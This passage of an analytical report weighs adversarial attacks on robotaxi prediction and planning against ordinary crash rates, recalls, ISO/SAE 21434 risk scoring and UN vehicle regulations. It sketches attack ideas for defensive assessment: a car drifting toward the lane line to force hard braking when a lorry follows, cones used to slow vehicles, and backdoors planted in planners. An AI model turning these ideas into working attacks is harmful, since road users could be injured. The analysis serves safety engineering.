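The study counts lost confidence as a separate harm, since frightened people may go back to older cars that protect them less well in a crash. The aftermath in Wuhan partly supports this, although regulators and the company reacted there, not just passengers. Baidu's service in the city was still suspended 100 days later, according to 数智研究社. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months. An attack that injured nobody could have the same effect on the entire industry.

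## How do these attacks compare with ordinary failures?

Automated vehicles already hurt people without being attacked, and the data are good enough to estimate how often. No such rate exists for attacks on prediction or planning, but we can work out how many attacks would do as much harm as ordinary driving and consider whether that number is plausible.

### How often robotaxis crash

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways:

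| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The bottom row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out to three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

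*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, which human drivers usually don't report, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes from several companies and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The study relies on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS's president said the result holds "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

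Like Waymo, Teoh and colleagues found about 81% fewer injury crashes, but their rate for human drivers was only 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's figure. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of the crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive most. The percentage is therefore more trustworthy than the number of injuries avoided.

Critics mostly object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it far too low a standard. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) concludes that we don't know yet. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic, and that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records their mileage. It also cites a tougher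 comparison with newer cars, in which it had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but this proves little because human drivers would have had only about one over that distance at the rate in the IIHS data.

Other operators publish too little mileage data to calculate a comparable rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023. They counted ten for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including crashes with test drivers. For Tesla, Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash every 57,000 miles over roughly 800,000 paid miles, or about 14 crashes. If Electrek counted every minor contact, its rate isn't comparable with the rates above.

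### Needless braking in the data

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, the kind that needless braking would cause. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 for human drivers over the same distance. For collisions at intersections, the reduction was 96%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the real difference could be zero.

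These data also miss some of the harm. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so it omits passengers hurt by hard braking alone. Injuries to test drivers suggest that this happens. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes workplace-safety records that TechCrunch examined. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 test-driver injuries at Waymo and Zoox over two years. Zoox drivers said in July 2026 that their cars still braked too hard.

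People outside the vehicle can get hurt too. Fortune (2024) reported on a federal investigation of Zoox after its cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them. An attacker who faked a cut-in would be trying to cause this kind of crash.

### What the recalls have in common

Most of the faults behind the robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026 were at least partly in prediction or planning, the same steps the attacks target.

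The school-bus recall is the clearest case. US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Some of its cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while the lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the fault, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The fault led to 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo finished installing a repair on 17 November 2025, but a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Most of the violations came after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving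 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that 3,791 Waymos had a planning error that made them slow down but not stop when they detected water on flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 Waymos that entered closed freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, seven of them by driving between cones. The software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

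Waymo updated the software in June, but Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports 11 more entries into closed lanes in October and November. A separate fault emerged when a Waymo stopped correctly for a police officer's hand signal, then drove on and hit another vehicle once passing traffic had hidden the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall for each fault in November, both covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

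The exception is a Zoox recall of 105 vehicles for a perception problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty car failed to recognise heavy smoke, entered a fire scene and braked hard, but nobody was hurt.

### How many attacks would do as much harm

For a fleet, the expected harm over a million miles is

harm = (f × h) + (a × s × k)

Here f is the number of ordinary failures per million miles and h the average harm from one. The number of attempted attacks per million miles is a, the share that succeed is s, and the average harm from a successful attack is k. The two halves are equal when

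successful attacks per year = m × f × h ÷ k

where m is the fleet's yearly mileage in millions. Waymo's city totals for March 2026 add up to 220.6 million miles, so it drove about 50.7 million in the next three months, or roughly 200 million a year.

Suppose harm means injury crashes, so that h is 1 and f is Waymo's rate of 0.67. Suppose also that one successful attack in ten injures somebody, which is an assumption because nobody has data on it. Then

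200 × 0.67 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 1,340 successful attacks per year

If one attempt in ten succeeded (also assumed), this would take 13,400 attempts, or 37 a day.

That calculation blames the vehicle too often, because it treats every injury crash as an ordinary failure by the vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo the main contributor in only five of the 64 crashes they studied, and possibly in five more. The table applies that share, 8% to 16%, to injury crashes, and also gives the result for serious injuries.

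| Ordinary harm to match | Crashes per year | Share of successful attacks causing such a crash (assumed) | Successful attacks per year to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 134 | 1 in 10 | 1,340 |
| Injury crashes that Waymo mainly caused (share assumed) | 11–21 | 1 in 10 | 110–210 |
| All serious-injury crashes | About 2 | 1 in 100 | About 220 |
| All serious-injury crashes, if attackers intend to maim | About 2 | 1 in 2 | About 4 |

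In the first three rows, attacks would have to be far more common than anything on record. The last row is more worrying, because Waymos are in so few serious crashes that a handful of determined attackers could double the number. The yearly rate of these crashes is uncertain, though. It is based on only three crashes and could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.5. The number of attacks needed also falls as the fleet gets safer. If Waymos injured people as often as human drivers do, the figure in the first row would be about 7,500.

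Suppose a single attack reaches Waymo's whole fleet while 2,000 of its 4,488 vehicles are moving, all 2,000 stop where they are, and 1% of the stops cause an injury crash. Under these assumptions, the attack would cause 20 injury crashes. When more than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, police reported no injuries, which by the rule of three is consistent with any injury-crash rate per stop up to about 3%. At 20 crashes per attack, it would take nearly seven attacks a year to match all of Waymo's injury crashes, but only one every year or two to match those Waymo mainly caused.

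Making the vehicles drive into traffic instead would require control of their software. Assuming half of them injured someone, such an attack would cause 1,000 injury crashes at once. One such attack every seven and a half years would equal the ordinary total.

### Why ordinary failures usually come first

Ordinary failures happen often enough to study. Waymo's engineers could find the school-bus fault by investigating a rise in violations, and regulators could later see that violations had continued. A company can test a defence against prediction attacks on a closed track, but it has no record of real attacks to show whether the defence reduced harm.

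Defences can also make ordinary driving worse. The ones that Zhang and colleagues tested made normal forecasts less accurate, though the effect on crashes is unknown. If a defence raised Waymo's injury crashes by 1%, or 1.3 a year, it would have to stop about 13 successful attacks a year to offset that, still assuming that one in ten injures someone. There is no evidence of that many attacks, so a defence that makes driving noticeably less safe is hard to justify today.

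### Where averages mislead

The case against relying on averages is strongest for attacks that can affect a whole fleet. An attack that happens once every seven and a half years won't appear in most years' data, so a company that bases its budget on last year's crashes will spend nothing on preventing it. Ordinary failures can also affect many vehicles at once, as the school-bus fault did, but an attacker can choose the time when an attack would do the most damage.

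The attack rate can also change abruptly when people learn how a vehicle fails. They can learn this from a public recall report, sometimes before the company has fully fixed the problem. Waymo filed its report on flooded roads while it was still developing the final repair, and in the meantime restricted where and when its cars drove.

Lost trust is harder to put into the formula, but it may be the largest item. Teoh and colleagues point out that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Neither crash was an attack, so ordinary failures can also have this effect.

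If Waymo's fleet stayed off the road for a year and human drivers covered its assumed 200 million miles, there would be about 620 more injury crashes based on Waymo's rates, or about 240 based on the IIHS rates. Both numbers are probably too high, because robotaxis drive some of those miles empty. Even so, an attack that hurt nobody could do more harm through the resulting shutdown than the fleet's ordinary crashes do in a year.

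Kara Kockelman, a professor of transport engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, considers hacking the biggest risk with automated vehicles. She also told Taiwan's Central News Agency in September 2026 that they are generally safer than human drivers, and could be five or even ten times as safe with enough support. Hacking can be the biggest remaining risk even if the total risk is small. But the harm she described was malware that forces vehicles to pause until someone fixes the problem. Her view therefore supports concern about break-ins and fleet stoppages, but gives little evidence about the danger from a driver who drifts toward the lane line.

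### Can one repair serve both?

Scenes that an attacker could build often arise by chance too, and fixing the ordinary failure should then remove the attack as well. A planner that stops for boxes outside its lane will also stop for rubbish left out on collection day. Ordinary clutter beside a parked car could expose part of the weakness that Yu and colleagues exploited with calculated placements.

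In the example of the hidden police officer, passing traffic blocked the car's view by accident, but someone could block it on purpose by parking a van there. If the car remembers the officer's signal until it sees a new one, it is safer in both cases.

That repair also shows one way the argument fails. As in the commercial cars that remember road signs, memory makes a real signal harder to hide, but the car may also obey a fake one for longer. Waymo's repair for construction zones has a similar drawback. The cars now slow down when they detect that they may be in one, which protects road workers but may make it easier to slow a robotaxi with a few stolen cones.

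A repair can also prevent most ordinary failures without stopping an attacker. If an update makes a false forecast ten times rarer in ordinary traffic, it removes about 90% of the ordinary harm, but an attacker who finds one of the remaining cases can repeat it as often as before.

Fixing ordinary failures does not protect against most backdoors. If the trigger never appears in normal traffic, engineers have no failure to repair. With a common trigger, such as another car braking, the false forecasts might show up as a strange pattern of errors. To protect against a backdoor, a company has to control who can change its data and software, which it would have little reason to do if it were only trying to prevent ordinary crashes.

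## How should engineers rate and treat the risk?

Engineers have to decide which weaknesses to fix first, usually without knowing how often anyone will exploit them. Vehicle standards provide procedures for this decision, but each standard covers a different cause of harm, and an adversarial trajectory doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

### Four standards for one needless stop

If a broken radar makes an ADS brake hard for a car that isn't cutting in, the fault falls under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2018) does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

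If nothing malfunctioned but the predictor misjudged a tired driver, ISO 21448 applies. That standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by gaps in the specification or by a sensor or algorithm that isn't good enough for the situation. It includes misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, but excludes cybersecurity threats.

If the other driver drifted on purpose, the security standard ISO/SAE 21434 may apply. If the predictor is a neural network, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), may also apply. It covers inadequate outputs from AI components, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Pavlitska and colleagues compared the main standards and found that ISO/PAS 8800 has the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning, while ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't explicitly mention deep neural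 networks.

Deliberate drifting may not count as an attack under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The driver breaks into nothing and may break no traffic rule. The standard doesn't require a break-in, since it defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions that realise a threat scenario. But a threat scenario must compromise a cybersecurity property of something valuable, such as its integrity. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains that data has integrity when it is complete and intact, with no unauthorised changes. The drifting driver changes no data, so on a strict reading this isn't an attack.

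On a broader reading it is one, because the standard describes a cybersecurity property as any attribute that can be worth protecting and gives integrity only as an example. Pavlitska and colleagues read it this way when they treat an unfamiliar object deliberately placed in front of a vehicle as a threat to the integrity of a neural network's behaviour.

The broader reading makes more sense, because the strict one would let the security team leave the drift to the safety team, whose own standard excludes deliberate threats. The safety team should still fix the overreaction, since tired drivers can trigger it too. But the safety team will normally ask how often such drifts occur, while the security team has to assume that an attacker will drift at the worst moment.

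### A TARA for the drifting car

A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) starts with the asset, which is what the team wants to protect. Here the asset is the ADS's choice of speed, and the property to protect is that the speed suits the actual traffic.

The team then describes the damage. In an example from Abouelnaga and Jakobs, an attacker forges messages to the brakes, making the vehicle brake fully at high speed for no reason and cause a collision. A false forecast of a lane change could cause the same collision.

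To rate the impact, the team considers harm to road users in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. It rates each negligible, moderate, major or severe, and bases the safety rating on the injury classes in ISO 26262. In the earlier braking example, a car running into the ADS would mostly cause neck injuries, but a lorry could cause serious ones. An attacker can wait for a lorry, so "major" is a reasonable safety rating, though a team that expected deaths would choose "severe".

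Next, the team works out the attack paths, which are the different ways someone could cause this damage. It rates the feasibility of each path by how much effort it takes. The standard's annexes include example tables for this, which Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce. Each of five factors adds points, and more points mean a harder attack:

| Factor | Points |
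|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

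A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The team combines this with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### The less an attacker needs to know

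Three attackers might want to make the ADS brake in front of a lorry. The white-box attacker has obtained the company's predictor, calculates a path that has to be accurate to a few centimetres, and uses a computer-controlled car to drive it. One black-box attacker does the same with a public predictor and hopes the path also works on the company's predictor. The other black-box attacker has seen a video of the trick and drifts half a metre toward the lane line. The points below are illustrative.

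| Factor | White-box, calculated path | Black-box, calculated path | Black-box, copied drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 18 | 4 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | High |
| Risk value with major impact | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If several attack paths lead to the same damage, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility rating. Here that rating belongs to the attacker who knows least, so the threat's risk value is 4, and keeping the predictor completely secret wouldn't lower it.

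In *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), one attack path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. The copied drift dominates both calculated paths, so engineers should deal with it first. They then need to reassess the calculated paths, because one of those may now be the easiest way to cause the damage.

However, one attack dominates another only if both cause the same damage. A simple drift can't hide a real lane change from the ADS, so an attack that does needs its own rating, probably with a severe impact and a lower feasibility.

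The five factors also leave out how often the attack works. They measure only effort, although the standard defines feasibility as the ease of *successfully* carrying out an attack. An attacker with the real predictor should succeed more often than one who relies on a path transferring from another predictor. A team could allow for this by adding time for failed attempts, or by testing how hard the vehicle brakes for a half-metre drift.

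### When the tables give odd answers

The time factor jumps from 4 to 17 points when an attack takes more than a month. If the black-box attacker who calculates a path needs five weeks instead of four, the total rises from 18 to 31. This lowers feasibility from medium to very low and the risk value from 3 to 1, even though no team can estimate an unknown attacker's schedule to within a week.

The knowledge factor can matter almost as much. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two versions of an attack on a simulated car's internal network. In both, the attacker feeds the steering control false readings of the car's position in its lane, so that the car steers out of the lane. One version requires confidential design data, while the other uses only recorded network traffic, from which the attacker learns what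 normal readings look like.

Both versions of the attack moved the car about 1.25 metres sideways and kept it out of its lane for over nine seconds. The version that needs design data scored 21 points, which means low feasibility, while the version that doesn't scored 8, which means high feasibility. Of the 13-point difference, seven points came from knowledge, three from expertise and three from time. With the impact rated severe, the risk value was 3 for the first version and 5 for the second. A team that assumes attackers need secret information will underrate the attack if somebody finds a way to do without it.

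The attacker in this experiment must already have access to the car's network, so the experiment doesn't show that attacking with an adversarial trajectory is easy. The simulated vehicle also weighed only 380 kilograms and drove at 20 km/h.

Another of their results is a stronger objection to the standard, because five attacks received the same risk value of 5 even though one was much harder to detect. At settings that gave false alarms 1% of the time in normal driving, none of seven monitoring methods flagged this stealthy attack more than 2.4% of the time. The best monitor flagged the four cruder attacks, such as sending random values, between 66% and 100% of the time. The risk values don't reflect this difference because none of the five factors used to calculate them measures whether anyone would notice an attack.

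The researchers suggest multiplying part of the risk value by the share of the attack that the best monitor misses. This leaves the stealthy attack's risk value at 4.91 and reduces the random-value attack's to 1.01. That reduction is too large, because an alarm helps only if the vehicle then does something safe. In the simulation, the random values still pushed the car almost 25 metres off course. An attack that uses a drifting car would also be much harder to detect, since every message in the ADS's network would be genuine.

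The rating also depends on the method. Besides the points system, the standard gives two example methods. One is based only on how the attacker reaches the target, and rates network access high, adjacent access medium, local access low and physical access very low. The other uses a scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Breier and Hou show that both methods rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, however weak the component is.

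None of the four kinds of access really describes driving next to a vehicle. A team that classed it as "physical" would give the copied drift a risk value of 1, compared with 4 under the points system.

Breier and Hou also point out that ratings change once somebody publishes an attack. They scored a hardware attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check. The attack scored 27 points (very low feasibility) for the first attacker, because finding the right position and timing takes months. It scored 11 (high feasibility) for someone who followed the published method on their own unit. Breier and Hou recommend rating attacks for such a follower, since vehicles stay in use for well over a decade. This is good advice for adversarial trajectories too, because a follower may need only a video.

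Other researchers cited by Breier and Hou found that the points system gives inconsistent results and that analysts understand "window of opportunity" very differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, blame bias, personal assumptions and missed details. They were promoting a tool that automates the work, but the drifting car example partly supports their complaint, since small changes in judgement change its rating a lot.

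### Rating a neural network's weaknesses

Pavlitska and colleagues tried to rate five weaknesses of neural networks in camera perception: poor performance in unfamiliar situations, heavy computing needs, decisions that are hard to explain, physically implausible outputs, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. They combined a TARA with ISO 26262's procedure for faults, which considers how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and whether a driver could still prevent the harm.

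The two procedures sometimes rated the same problem differently. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, had a relatively low safety impact but were a bigger security concern, because an attacker could cause them on purpose. This supports using both procedures for prediction as well. The fault procedure lowers the rating when a situation is rare, but an attacker can create that situation or wait for it.

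The ratings are weak evidence. The researchers assigned them by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts, and call them subjective. They rated poisoning of the training images as highly feasible because adding an image is easy. That may be true of a dataset collected from the internet, but the rating seems too high for a robotaxi company that records its own images.

The rating also doesn't account for the size of the fleet. Suppose an employee plants a backdoor in the planner. A reasonable score might be 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 11 for strictly confidential knowledge, 1 for opportunity and none for equipment. The total of 22 means low feasibility, so the risk value is only 3 even if the impact is severe. The backdoor would rank below the copied drift, although it could affect thousands of vehicles at once.

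The example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 has no rating above "severe", however many people are hurt. EVITA, an older method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, handles this better because it rates severe injuries in one vehicle 2, fatal injuries in one vehicle 3, and fatal injuries in several vehicles 4. A team using the standard could add a similar rating, or put attacks that can reach the whole fleet on a separate list with its own priorities.

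### Are the ratings good enough to order the work?

Defenders of TARA can reply that its ratings are meant to set priorities, not to measure probability. The standard defines feasibility as the ease of carrying out an attack, and Yang and colleagues describe TARA as a way to identify, analyse and prioritise risks. Pavlitska and colleagues likewise say they wanted to highlight the areas that need attention. On this view, a rating of "high" means that engineers should look at the problem soon, even though nobody has carried out the attack.

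This is a good answer to the complaint that a rating of 4 doesn't predict the number of attacks per year, but it doesn't address complaints about how the ratings rank attacks. If one extra week or a different example method moves an attack from near the top of the list to the bottom, the list is a poor guide to what to fix first. Ties are also a problem, because if five attacks are rated 5, the team has to choose between them on other grounds.

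A sensible team would therefore rate each attack under several assumptions and record those assumptions. If the rating barely changes, the team can act on it. If it varies from 1 to 4, as it does for the drifting car, a day of tests on a closed track is more useful than further discussion of the scoring.

### What each treatment stops

The standard allows a company to avoid a risk (for example, by keeping its vehicles off motorways), reduce it with technical measures, share it through insurance or contracts, or accept it. A company that accepts a risk on the basis of an assumption should write down the assumption and watch for signs that it is wrong.

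Most of the engineering work goes into reducing the risk. The measures differ a lot in which attacks they affect:

| Treatment | What it helps against | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit how far one forecast can change the plan | False cut-ins and other brief forecast errors | Errors that last, and attacks that hide a real danger | Slower reaction to some real dangers |
| Check that movements are physically possible | Sudden jumps from false sensor data | A path that a real car drives | May reject a real but unusual movement, such as a skid |
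| Use safer fallback manoeuvres | The harm after a needless stop | A person who stands in the way | More complicated software and more situations to test |
| Search for attacks in simulation | Weaknesses that the simulator can reproduce | Anything the simulator leaves out | Computing time, and engineers to fix what it finds |
| Control training data and updates | Backdoors and malicious updates | Everything done from the road | Slower development |
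| Release updates in stages | Faults that appear quickly | Rare faults and delayed triggers | Safety repairs reach most vehicles later |
| Log suspicious incidents | Repeated attacks | The first attack | Storage, and less privacy for other drivers |

Limiting the effect of a forecast is the most direct defence against the drifting car. The ADS could brake gently at first and brake hard only if the forecast persists or the other car actually crosses the line. In a new TARA, this would probably lower the impact from major to moderate, because a driver behind can cope with gentle braking more easily. With feasibility still high, the risk value would fall from 4 to 3. The limit should work best against short-lived errors. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks that had to last three seconds caused large errors much less often.

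Physical checks are cheap and worth having, but they can't stop an adversarial trajectory.

A fallback manoeuvre can itself cause harm. Stopping in the lane is simple to program but can be dangerous, as it was when robotaxis stopped on an elevated ring road in Wuhan. Driving slowly to the roadside is usually safer, but it requires working sensors and somewhere to stop. If an attacker can trigger the fallback, the team should rate the damage it could cause.

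Engineers can use simulation to find weaknesses before attackers do. They should search for attacks that cause bad driving as well as bad predictions, and repeat the worst cases on a test track. They should also protect the results, because these describe working attacks.

Controls on data and updates are the main defence against attacks on a whole fleet, though they do nothing about drifting cars. A company can record where each training example came from, restrict who can change it, and require two people to approve a release. A digital signature on an update proves that it came from the company and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature doesn't help if the company, or a supplier it trusts, was forced to add something malicious.

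Staged updates limit the damage from faults and attacks that earlier checks miss. Suppose a company first sends an update to 1% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. Those vehicles cover 40,000 miles in the first week. A fault that appears every 1,000 miles would show up about 40 times, but one that appears every million miles would have only a 4% chance of showing up. A backdoor with a trigger date after the full release would stay hidden throughout the staged rollout.

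Engineers can use logs to correct their risk ratings. A rise in false lane-change forecasts may mean that drivers have started to exploit the weakness, and a fall after an update suggests that the update helped.

### Braking for false and real threats

Any limit on the ADS's response to a forecast also affects its response to a real cut-in. Similarly, many of the defences that researchers have tested on predictors made normal forecasts worse.

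A simple calculation shows roughly how large the trade-off is. Suppose an ADS is driving at 30 m/s when a car alongside its lane, travelling at 20 m/s, starts to drift toward the line. After one second, the ADS can tell whether the car is cutting in. If it is, the ADS brakes at 8 m/s² until it matches the car's speed; if not, it stops braking and holds its new speed. The driver behind the ADS, also initially travelling at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² to match the ADS's speed.

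| What the ADS does in the first second | Room needed ahead if the cut-in is real | Room needed behind if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 6 metres | 12 metres |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 10 metres | 5 metres |
| Doesn't brake | 16 metres | None |

Gentle braking is a good compromise. Compared with full braking, it needs four more metres ahead but seven fewer behind. Ignoring the drift protects the driver behind but needs ten more metres ahead than full braking, which is a serious drawback if most drifts toward the line are real lane changes.

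No fixed braking limit is best in every situation, but the ADS can measure the gaps ahead and behind. It should brake gently or wait if it has 20 metres ahead and a lorry 10 metres behind, and brake fully if it has 8 metres ahead and an empty road behind. A planner that accounts for the rear gap removes much of what an attacker gains by waiting for a lorry.

The attacker can still look for a case in which both gaps are short. With eight metres ahead and a lorry eight metres behind, full braking is unsafe if the cut-in is false, and gentle braking is unsafe if it is real. The lorry also needs more room than the table shows, because it usually can't brake as hard as a car. The ADS has to prevent this situation by gradually slowing down to open more room ahead when a lorry follows too closely. This makes the trip slower, and other drivers will sometimes move into the space.

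## What do regulators require, and does it match the risk?

Vehicle security laws mostly cover break-ins to a vehicle's electronics, and automated driving laws mostly cover ordinary safety. A driver who misleads a robotaxi by drifting toward the lane line doesn't fit well under either. Regulators could still act on the bad driving that results, but they have much less control over a supplier acting on a foreign government's orders.

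### The threats a carmaker must consider

The main international rule on vehicle security is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE hosts WP.29, the forum where countries agree on vehicle rules. The regulation applies in the EU, Japan and dozens of other countries, but not in the United States or China.

Where the regulation is mandatory, a manufacturer can't sell a new type of vehicle until an approval authority has checked its security. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must also carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle type and protect the vehicle type against the risks it finds. The assessment has to cover every threat in the regulation's Annex 5, "as well as any other relevant risk".

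Most of Annex 5 concerns hacking, such as forged messages, viruses and tampered updates, and little of it concerns sensors. One entry covers "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor" and gives the example of using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. Another covers interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", which could include aiming a laser at a lidar. But the protection listed for that entry is to secure "systems that have remote access", which wouldn't stop a laser.

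The NIS Cooperation Group interprets the list more generously, as explicitly covering manipulated and spoofed sensor inputs. It concludes that the current rules, if companies implement them properly, address adversarial attacks on driving AI. That seems too optimistic, because the entries on spoofing are about messages, such as satellite positioning signals or broadcasts from other vehicles, and the main protection is to check that each message is authentic. That check doesn't help against a drifting car or a piece of cardboard with writing on it, because neither sends a message to authenticate.

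An authority could argue that "any other relevant risk" covers these attacks. A manufacturer could reply that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection "from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and that a car changing its position in its lane is not such a threat. Both readings are defensible, so a lot depends on the manufacturer's own assessment.

The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that Regulation 155 maps closely onto ISO/SAE 21434 (*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, 2026). The unstable TARA ratings matter legally because the regulation requires authorities to test a sample of the security measures, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated high. If the manufacturer gives the drifting car a risk value of 1 instead of 4, the authority is less likely to test it.

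Regulation 155 is clearer about backdoors. Annex 5 lists "hardware or software, engineered to enable an attack", and manufacturers must identify and manage the risks from their suppliers. However, the only protection it lists is following best practices in development, and testing a sample of vehicles is very unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger.

The regulation also leaves out robotaxi operators that buy their vehicles from a manufacturer. The UK's *UN R155* (2026), a paper for one of WP.29's expert groups, notes that these operators are the manufacturer's customers, not its suppliers. A hacker who gets into an operator's computers could send the vehicles unauthorised requests, and the new UN rules on ADS allow operators to switch the ADS off remotely. The UK therefore proposes that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators which minimum security controls they need.

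China has its own mandatory security standard, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will apply to existing types from 2028. It specifies technical tests for external connections, communications, software updates and data, but none of these tests would affect an attacker who only drives badly near the vehicle.

### Comparing the ADS with a careful driver

WP.29 adopted two sets of rules for ADS on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. It covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and quadricycles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has similar content and also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United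 States.

Regulation 185 should enter into force in early 2027, since a new UN Regulation normally does so about six months after the UN notifies governments. The Global Technical Regulation has no comparable date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country must start its own process to adopt all or part of it. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

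Both sets of rules are built around a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its use. Japan's delegate told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests, as UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records. But authorities may still require audits, demonstrations or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

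According to the law firm Shoosmiths' summary, *UN automated driving regulation*, the regulation's central requirement is that automated vehicles be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets almost the same standard, that of "careful and competent human drivers".

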